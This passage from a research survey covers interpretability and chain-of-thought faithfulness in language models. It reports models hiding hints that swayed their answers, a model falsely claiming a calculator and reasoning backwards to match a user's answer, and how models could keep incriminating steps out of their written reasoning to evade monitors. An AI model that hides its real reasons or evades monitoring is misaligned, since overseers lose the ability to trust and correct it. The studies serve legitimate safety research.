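None of these methods is the one taught in schools, though Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked, wrote that it had carried the one. But the methods do use the properties of the numbers that should determine the answer. The last digits of 36 and 59 determine the last digit of their sum, and the sizes of the numbers determine its size. In this sense the models' way of adding is acceptable, unlike judging an inference by counting shared words.

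It is less certain how far the method extends. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums below 100 + 100 right, and Llama3.1-8B got 98 percent. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether Llama3-8B failed when too few of its heuristics covered a question. The questions it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but these neurons gave less total support to the correct answer. Rules that make the right answer only somewhat more likely than nearby numbers will sometimes produce a nearby number instead.

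These two studies used only numbers and answers that fit in a single token, as 226 does in all the models they tested. Adding two 20-digit numbers requires coordinating many tokens, often with carries that pass from one to the next. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) offers a plausible reason why large models may not have a general way to do this: they never had to learn systematic carrying from their training data. That explanation fits the finding of Sutter and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B could still add after they deleted what looked like its record of the carry. The paper also describes a small model, trained on multiplication with spaces between the digits, that does represent the carry explicitly.

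A model can also have a sound mechanism for one step of a task and an unreliable one for the next. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82 percent of the month questions correctly when the offset was at most a year. On questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its internal state into an ordinary addition problem still produced the correct total 63 percent of the time. The model had often computed the right total, such as 30, and then failed to convert it to the right month, in this case June. A tester who saw only the wrong answer might have concluded that the model couldn't add.

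### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, so they are a poor guide to how often a model's reasoning will be readable. The researchers say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Some of the rest is in the error terms. The best transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent on the researchers' scale, where 0 would be perfect. An error term can affect the output, but researchers can't tell what it represents or where it came from. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. At the scrambled words, the graph was almost entirely error, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem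 by tracing the model's own neurons. On a test of whether verbs agree with their subjects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour, although that task is much simpler than spotting a disguised request.

The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information moved from one position to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(b)" on the correct option. It leaves out the step of most interest, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found some features for "correct answer" by hand and could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

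Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone whose name it recognises, researchers have to work out why those features were inactive, but an ordinary graph includes only active ones.

Anthropic estimated that reading a graph takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic has released software that lets anyone produce graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), but someone still has to interpret them. Even specialists mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues, looking only at example texts, at first thought a feature for "6 and 9" meant "the sum ends in 5".

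Each graph describes a single prompt, which is the most serious limit on using the graphs to judge whether a model's reasoning will carry over to new cases. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features seem to do the same job in different contexts, so two graphs may look different even when the mechanism is the same. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the amount of shared machinery they find as a lower bound. But they say they can't guarantee that a mechanism operates beyond the examples they studied. Addition is an exception, because they could check its features on every two-digit sum.

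### How much the interventions confirm

The researchers acknowledge that their substitute might reach the right outputs in the wrong way, but they tested the traced steps in the original model. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model. That correlation is good for a method of this kind.

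The tests were fairly easy to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also held the attention weights fixed. Some of the effects on intermediate features had to agree with the graph regardless of what the original model was doing, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the results were similar one layer later but diverged more with each additional layer.

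An intervention can confirm a step that researchers have traced, but it can't rule out other steps they haven't. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on nearly every prompt they examined. They say that searching a model for dangerous reasoning with these methods and finding none would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because they might well have missed it.

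## Comparing the written reasoning with the internal computation

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning in minutes, without access to its activations, whereas an attribution graph can take an expert hours to read. Many researchers therefore take the written reasoning as an account of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of the past year's papers using chain of thought (244 of 1,000) treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

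A model's written reasoning can mislead readers by omitting something that determined the answer, such as a suggestion from the user, or by describing steps the model never carried out. Researchers can detect some omissions by changing the question and comparing the answers, but they usually have to look inside the model to detect invented steps.

### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to reasoning questions, for example by attributing one of the answers to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the cues systematically influenced the models' answers but never appeared in their written reasoning.

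Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, mention the hints that influence their answers. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). If a model answers A without a hint and C with a hint that points to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, in 39 percent. When further training made models use hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

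Young repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Hints in words changed the answer in 10,276 of about 30,000 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these. The acknowledgment rate depended on both the hint and the model. Across models, it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

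| What the hint told the model | Changed answers where the model acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

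These rates are for the reasoning that models write before they answer. People who see only the final answer would miss most of the admissions. In a rougher keyword count, models referred to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, referred to it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and never in its answers.

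Absolute faithfulness rates are less reliable than they look. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) reran the original test on thirty models and also couldn't reproduce the R1 results. The choice of language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint may partly explain the discrepancy. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the rate was close to the published one, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same texts to be much more faithful. Comparisons between models or hints within one study are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

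The rerun also tested Anthropic's claim that its recent models no longer used hints often enough for the test to work. Every model, including Claude Fable 5, still changed some answers to match wrong hints, although newer Claude models did so less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by a user's opinion but often followed what looked like leaked grading code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, as does Anthropic for its newest models, so a model may have mentioned a hint in text that the testers couldn't see.

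All thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct than when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model could sometimes answer without help. A model given the right answer can write a sound argument for it, so the reader has little reason to suspect that the hint played a part.

### Incomplete or false?

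In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A transformer carries out many computations in parallel, so a text that presents one step after another must leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints far more often when allowed more computation at answering time, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings.

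No readable text could list everything that influenced an answer, but an auditor would want to know about a hint that changed the answer, and leaving it out can hide a bad reason. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* describes how a model could leave out the hint without writing anything obviously false. The hint nudges the model's choices as it writes, and the reasoning still sounds plausible, so a reader who checks for gaps in the logic may find none.

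### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with the computation that produced it. In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that the model computed the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied, and got the right result, 0.8.

In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, and the model seems to have guessed. They couldn't rule out a computation that their method misses, such as a bias towards digits that are common in cosines.

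The third problem used the same cosine, multiplied by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, so it had worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a step towards it. The real cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so the user's answer was too high.

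Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, which supports this interpretation. When the researchers varied the user's suggestion in the cosine problem, the model's reasoning ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. When they did the same in the square-root problem, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always ended with the correct answer.

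This is good evidence that two similar-looking pieces of written reasoning can come from very different computations, only one of which a designer would accept. However, the researchers chose artificial problems and already suspected what they would find. Their graphs also don't show why the model attended to the user's answer.

The model also gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for that answer instead showed the two paths described earlier. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through weight adjustments that make its answers more accurate. Nothing in this process gives it access to its own method, so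 an untrue explanation needn't be an attempt to deceive.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also settle on an answer early and keep writing as if it were undecided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by trying to predict the final answer at many points in the written reasoning, in three ways. They trained a probe on the activations, interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

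On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the interrupted model often gave the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA questions, the probe, the interrupted model and the text-reading model all started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's and the text-reading model's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

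Boppana and colleagues call the early-answer cases "performative" reasoning. The term may be too strong, since a student who suspects the answer is B can still have good reasons to check it. The researchers also found that written changes of mind, such as going back to correct a step, occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift between answers, so at least some of the visible hesitation seems to be real.

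### When the test changes the mechanism

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written steps by altering one and seeing what happens. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's CoT*, where GPT-OSS-20B adds pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. If the researchers change the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on the text should continue with 641.

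On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3 percent of the time. Even at the last step, where it only had to copy the sum, it gave the original sum about half the time. When the researchers let it continue, it openly corrected the error in 73.3 percent of the 60 cases they read by hand. In another 10 percent it reached the right answer through a made-up calculation, such as 252 + 500 − 325 instead of 252 + 175, and in 13.3 percent it gave the right answer without explaining why it had dropped the faulty steps.

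The model might mostly ignore its written steps, or it might rely on them in normal use and stop when it detects an error. To test the second possibility, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention weights on ordinary sums and imposed them on altered ones, so that it couldn't shift its attention away from the altered number. At the second addition, this raised the share of answers that followed the altered number from 21.1 to 73.3 percent. Imposing attention weights from other altered sums gave only 14.7 percent, so fixing the attention doesn't by itself explain the increase.

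The model probably does use this written step in ordinary sums, and testing it makes the model switch to another route. That complicates the planted-error experiments described at the start, in which models recovered from mistakes without correcting them in writing. Those models may have computed the answer internally only because someone had inserted a mistake. Forcing the attention weights is also an intervention, so 73.3 percent isn't a pure measure of normal behaviour either, and the experiment covers only one easy task. Still, it shows that researchers who only read a model's activations can't be sure the model uses what they find there, and that changing the activations may make the model use something else.

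### Checking each step against its graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the comparison. They split the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B into steps and built an attribution graph for each step. They summarised each graph as a set of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they were activated, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct.

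Accuracy here is the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives the results for logical expressions, arithmetic, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The last column shows the best result from nine simpler methods, which use the model's output probabilities or activations.

| Tested on | Trained on logic | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on school problems | Best simpler method |
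|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9% | 61.6% | 45.8% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 69.6% | 92.5% | 55.1% | 76.5% |
| School problems | 44.4% | 57.0% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs of correct and incorrect steps differ, since the classifier beat every simpler method on the task it was trained on. But it did much worse on other tasks, sometimes worse than guessing. It seems to have learned what mistakes look like in one kind of problem, and the researchers conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. Checking a new kind of reasoning would first require many examples with known errors.

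Even the best result would be hard to use. To catch 95 percent of the wrong arithmetic steps, the classifier would also flag 37 percent of the correct ones. Only 1.2 percent of the steps were wrong, so about 97 of every 100 flagged steps would be correct. The method also requires a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for every layer on 10 billion tokens of text, using 32 high-end processors, and they have to compute a new graph for each written step. They describe the method as a scientific instrument and say it requires too much computation for routine checking.

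In two cases, the researchers used a graph to correct a mistake by the model. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active feature for multiplication. When they switched that feature off, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected the other mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. We can't tell from two examples how often such repairs succeed.

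The classifier also differs from the hint tests because it predicts whether a step is correct. A correct step can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and the classifier should flag a mistake even when the step accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

### Features for reasoning, or for the words around it

If some features were active only when a model was really reasoning, researchers could use them to tell real reasoning from imitation. Several groups have looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but break down a single activation into features instead of reproducing what an MLP layer does. The groups compare texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that don't, and pick the features that differ most. But reasoning texts also contain more words like "so", "wait" and "let", and a feature might respond to those words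 rather than to the reasoning.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 20 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 features with the largest differences and inserted a few of the words that most activated those features into ordinary text. This was enough to activate 59 to 94 percent of the features, depending on the combination.

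For features that passed this test, the researchers had a language model guess what each one detected and write counterexamples. One counterexample, a casual complaint about a noisy coffee machine written in the style of someone thinking aloud, activated a supposed reasoning feature. Others contained real reasoning in a different style and did not activate it. None of the features they analysed met their criteria for a reasoning feature. Strengthening the most promising ones left the models' scores on reasoning tests about the same or slightly lower.

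This is strong evidence against a popular way of finding reasoning features. It is weaker evidence that models contain no features that do reasoning, because the criteria require a feature to respond to reasoning across many subjects. The feature for "6 and 9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku takes part in real calculations but would fail that requirement. Reasoning may well consist of many specific features like this one, with no feature for reasoning in general.

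### When a model has to write its steps down

The best defence of written reasoning is that a forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps, so on a long enough problem the model has to store intermediate results in the text and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the text to working memory. If the model can't solve the problem without the text, it must be using at least part of it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which suggests treating the text as a scratchpad and asking whether it contains enough information to monitor the model in practice.

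In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) tested this on 11 models, extending earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini. Some hints gave the answer directly, while others had to be worked out, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

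With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that answer when there was no hint. The difference was largest for GPT-5.5, at 38 percentage points. With hints that required calculation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used such a hint wrote out the calculation. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to work out the harder hints silently, or just less inclined to use them.

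Dhoot therefore also measured how much each model needed to write to work out different hints. Most had to write out a multiplication of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do it without writing. Models usually mentioned a hint even when they could have worked it out without writing, and they left it out no more than 30 percent of the time in any combination of model and task. That is reassuring about current models, but mentioning a hint out of habit gives less protection than needing to write it out. Dhoot warns that the habit could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

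In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, OpenAI found that longer written reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But Chen and colleagues had found that written reasoning was longer when it omitted hints the model had used, so length alone doesn't make a particular text trustworthy.

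Better models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 has improved at this, which suggests that monitoring written reasoning is becoming less protective for tasks of a given difficulty. Monitoring also works only if the text stays in language people can understand, and a model could in principle need its notes but write them in a form no monitor can read. Monitors need the full text, because a summary or final answer may leave out the revealing part.

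Even if all these conditions hold, the model only has to write out the steps it can't do internally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* accepts that a model could write out harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating ones internally. On hard tasks, written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a model's competence than of its motives. For example, going along with a user's opinion takes much less computation than solving a hard physics problem, so a model might have to write out the physics but not its reason for favouring one answer.

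## Predicting behaviour on unseen questions from internal mechanisms

If researchers understand how a model answers familiar questions, they should be able to predict how it will answer unfamiliar ones. The most direct test is to study the model's internals on familiar inputs, predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and check the prediction. The prediction can be about a single answer, such as whether it is correct, or about the general rule the model will follow on a new kind of input.

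### Checking whether the mechanism is still at work

Huang and colleagues predict how reliable a model's individual answers to new questions are. They expect an answer to be less reliable if it didn't come from the mechanism behind the model's correct answers to familiar questions. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether an answer came from that mechanism.

Huang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the price task, in which the model decides whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found that a similar model makes two comparisons and answers "yes" if the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. Using distributed alignment search, they located the results of both comparisons in the activations at the item's price. The result for the lower bound was in layers 8 to 10, and the result for the upper bound was in layers 11 and 12.

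Suppose the new question is whether an item that costs 6 lira falls between 4 and 9 lira, and the model answers "yes". If the answer came from the mechanism, the model must have found that the price is above the lower bound. To check, the researchers take a correctly answered dollar question, such as whether a $5 item costs between $8 and $12. The answer is "no" only because $5 is below $8. They then replace the result of that lower-bound comparison with the result from the lira run. The output should change to "yes", since $5 is already below $12. If it stays "no", the lira run probably didn't contain a usable result for the lower bound, and the model's "yes" came from somewhere else.

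They check the upper bound in the same way, for example with a $7 item and bounds of $2 and $5. They repeat the swaps with many dollar questions and base the forecast on how consistently the output changes as expected. However, the model may save work by skipping the upper bound when the price is already too low, so there may be no second result to find.

Counterfactual simulation doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the new question, because the researchers can work out what each swap should do from the answer the model gave. But they have to run the model on that question first, so the method is better suited to catching likely errors as they occur than to predicting them in advance.

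Value probing is an alternative that needs less computation. The researchers train a classifier on familiar questions to read the result of a comparison from the activations at the place they have located. They then use the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. If the activation from the lira run lies halfway between the usual patterns for "above" and "below", the classifier's confidence will be low, and the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

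### Forecasting errors on altered questions

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks. Besides the price task (PriceTag), the model had to find the name that appears only once in a sentence (IOI), name the country a city is in (RAVEL), and answer multiple-choice questions (MMLU). In the last task (UnlearnHP), the model had to follow instructions to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage came from.

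They measured success by AUC-ROC, also used for the classifier that checked written steps. This is the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. They compared their methods with the model's own confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) and with an ordinary probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activation at the end of the question. The table shows scores on familiar questions and then on altered ones, for one alteration per task. The scores for confidence and counterfactual simulation are from the best version of each.

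| Task | Alteration | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Different currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| IOI | Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL | Worked examples all from one country | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.93 |
| MMLU | Extra, misleading option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
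| UnlearnHP | Longer passage | 0.68 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.83 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.92 → 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered versions and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The ordinary probe did best on familiar price questions, but it did only a little better than guessing when the currency changed, evidently because it had learned signs of error specific to the dollar questions.

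Confidence also became less informative as the questions got harder. In one version of the city task, the model saw two example cities from the same country and then had to place a city from another country. When the examples were from Vietnam, the model was right 89 percent of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When they were from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and confidence's score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

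These results are the best evidence so far that knowing a language model's mechanism helps to predict its errors on unfamiliar inputs, but the method depends heavily on that knowledge. For the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from law to abstract algebra, the researchers knew only how the model picks an option, and counterfactual simulation predicted errors on the familiar versions slightly less well than the model's confidence did. The method also requires many extra runs of the model for each question. And because half the answers in every test set were wrong, the scores don't show how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

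Finding a place in the model that controls its output isn't always enough to predict its mistakes. Some places in early layers passed the swap tests almost perfectly but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model easily computes what is stored there, whether or not its final answer is right. To predict errors, researchers need to find a step that sometimes goes wrong.

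### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which rule a model would follow on unseen inputs by examining it only on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The strings to accept were all properly nested, like `(())`, and the strings to reject all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `()))`. A model could therefore classify every string correctly either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. All the models reached at least 99 percent accuracy on such strings.

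The string `())(` separates the two rules. It has two brackets of each kind, so a model that counts will accept it. But the third bracket has no matching opening bracket before it, so a model that checks nesting will reject it. On 1,000 strings like this, 66 models accepted every one, as counting predicts, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent. Most of the others fell in between.

Eighteen one-layer models instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it accepts half of the ones they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, this is an example of the earlier problem that a mechanism with no visible effect on familiar inputs can determine the answer on unfamiliar ones.

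To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each compute their own set of weights. The models give their verdict at a marker at the end of the string, so the researchers measured how much weight each head gave to each bracket from that marker. Some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point from the rest. In `())(`, the number of opening brackets minus closing ones goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so such a head would give the third bracket either more or less weight than all the others. A model needs this information to check nesting but not to count. The researchers therefore predicted that a model would check nesting on new strings if it had a head that separated the two kinds of position in at least 80 percent of the familiar strings containing both.

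Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as predicted. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

A model's number of layers and amount of weight decay predicted its rule even better than its attention heads did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 against 0.85. But the heads were the better predictor for models whose combination of settings was absent from the data used to fit the predictor. They scored 0.73 on these models, while the settings scored 0.54, little better than chance.

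The researchers found a similar sign in 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary, so the models could use either rule. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Some models had an early attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary in familiar sentences. About 76 percent of the models with such a head mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences, and 85 percent of the models that mostly followed the correct rule had such a head.

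### A sign that works against the rule

Li and colleagues tested whether the models use the heads that track nesting to check it. They made the attention weights uniform, which removes the attention pattern but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently gave more weight to positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Removing this pattern made models with these heads worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as we would expect if they were using it. Other heads showed the pattern only when the whole string had more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise gave more weight to the remaining positions. Removing the pattern made models with this second type of head better at rejecting badly nested strings. The second type therefore predicted well that a model would check nesting, even though it made the model worse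 at doing so.

Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. Li and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful heads either are a by-product of learning to check nesting or malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the English models, removing the predictive pattern made almost no difference.

### Does a forecast need a cause?

Researchers disagree about whether predictions of a model's behaviour should rest on a causal account of the model. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues reply that a feature can be useful for prediction regardless of its causal role, and that other sciences often rely on correlations, such as the link geneticists have found between red hair and how people respond to painkillers.

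Li and colleagues also doubt that causal tests are as reliable as people assume. Making attention uniform lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but it had large effects on new ones. Testing only familiar strings might have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings.

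The two groups made different kinds of forecast. Li and colleagues had many similar models whose behaviour they could check, so they could measure how often a sign accompanied a rule. Leading commercial models usually have no such population. Huang and colleagues forecast one model's behaviour on different questions, and the probe that did not use causal information failed when the currency changed. The bracket signs also became less accurate for models trained with unfamiliar settings.

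A correlation can be good enough for a warning, but if nobody knows why it holds, it is hard to know when it will stop holding. It is also a poor guide to repairs. For example, a developer who strengthened the unhelpful bracket heads to increase nesting might well have reduced it.

Knowing where the causes are isn't enough to predict behaviour reliably either. Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the places that held the two price comparisons, and its score still fell from 0.96 to 0.69 with the new currency. Counterfactual simulation was more robust, perhaps because it tests how the activation affects the output.

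### Comparing circuits across versions of a task

For most tasks, nobody has a full causal account. Researchers can still measure which parts of a model matter for each version of a task, and check whether the same parts matter across versions, without working out what each part does.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) calls a model's circuit stable if the same connections matter across different versions of a task. To measure this, he scored each connection by how much the model's performance changed without it, then compared how the connections ranked in different versions.

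He applied this to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as it added numbers of one to eight digits. The circuits fell into separate groups depending on which number was longer, although a model that adds well should handle an eight-digit number plus a three-digit one the same way as the reverse. In some cases, swapping the two lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percent. Within a group, accuracy fell gradually as the numbers got longer.

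A stable circuit isn't always desirable. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to "not True" doesn't change its value, yet the model used a different circuit for such expressions when they had brackets, and its performance fell by 40 percent. In expressions with "and", brackets can change the value. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, but "(not True) and False" is false. A model should treat these differently, and phi-1.5 did. Someone who uses stability to judge a model therefore has to know which differences should matter.

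Sun identified each circuit using the same type of question whose accuracy he wanted to explain. His results link changes in a circuit to changes in performance, but they don't show that he could have predicted that performance from familiar questions alone.

### Sums written in words

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, came closer to a forecast. They asked whether a model that can solve "44 + 22" will also solve "forty-four plus twenty-two". They gave 13 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 problems in addition and subtraction, written in numerals and in three languages.

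To find the circuit for numerals, they compared each problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the difference between the model's two answers, which doesn't require knowing the correct ones, and took the top 1 percent as the circuit. They found a circuit for each language in the same way and measured its overlap with the numeral circuit as the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also measured how strongly each problem written in words engaged the numeral circuit.

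| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy (87.4% for numerals) | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the numeral circuit | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Median correlation of circuit use with a correct answer, across problems | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Variance in correctness attributed to circuit use, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
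| Variance in correctness attributed to answer entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits shared about a quarter of their neurons, while two random selections of 1 percent of the neurons would share about one in a hundred. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish. The correlation for Italian was not statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only 13 models that got few Italian problems right.

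Models were more likely to solve problems that engaged the numeral circuit more strongly. This correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Because it compares problems given to the same model, it avoids a weakness of correlations across models, which can mislead because a generally better model might have both more overlap and higher accuracy for unrelated reasons. The researchers also confirmed the circuit's causal role by swapping its activations.

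But answer entropy is a simpler way to forecast errors. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is high when the model is unsure. Anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate it without looking inside the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, entropy explained about as much as circuit use in English and clearly more in the other two languages. Circuit use still added some information in all three, and it did at least as well as two probes trained on thousands of numeral problems. Entropy is the better choice here for simply deciding which answers to double-check, but circuit use also gives some idea of what went wrong.

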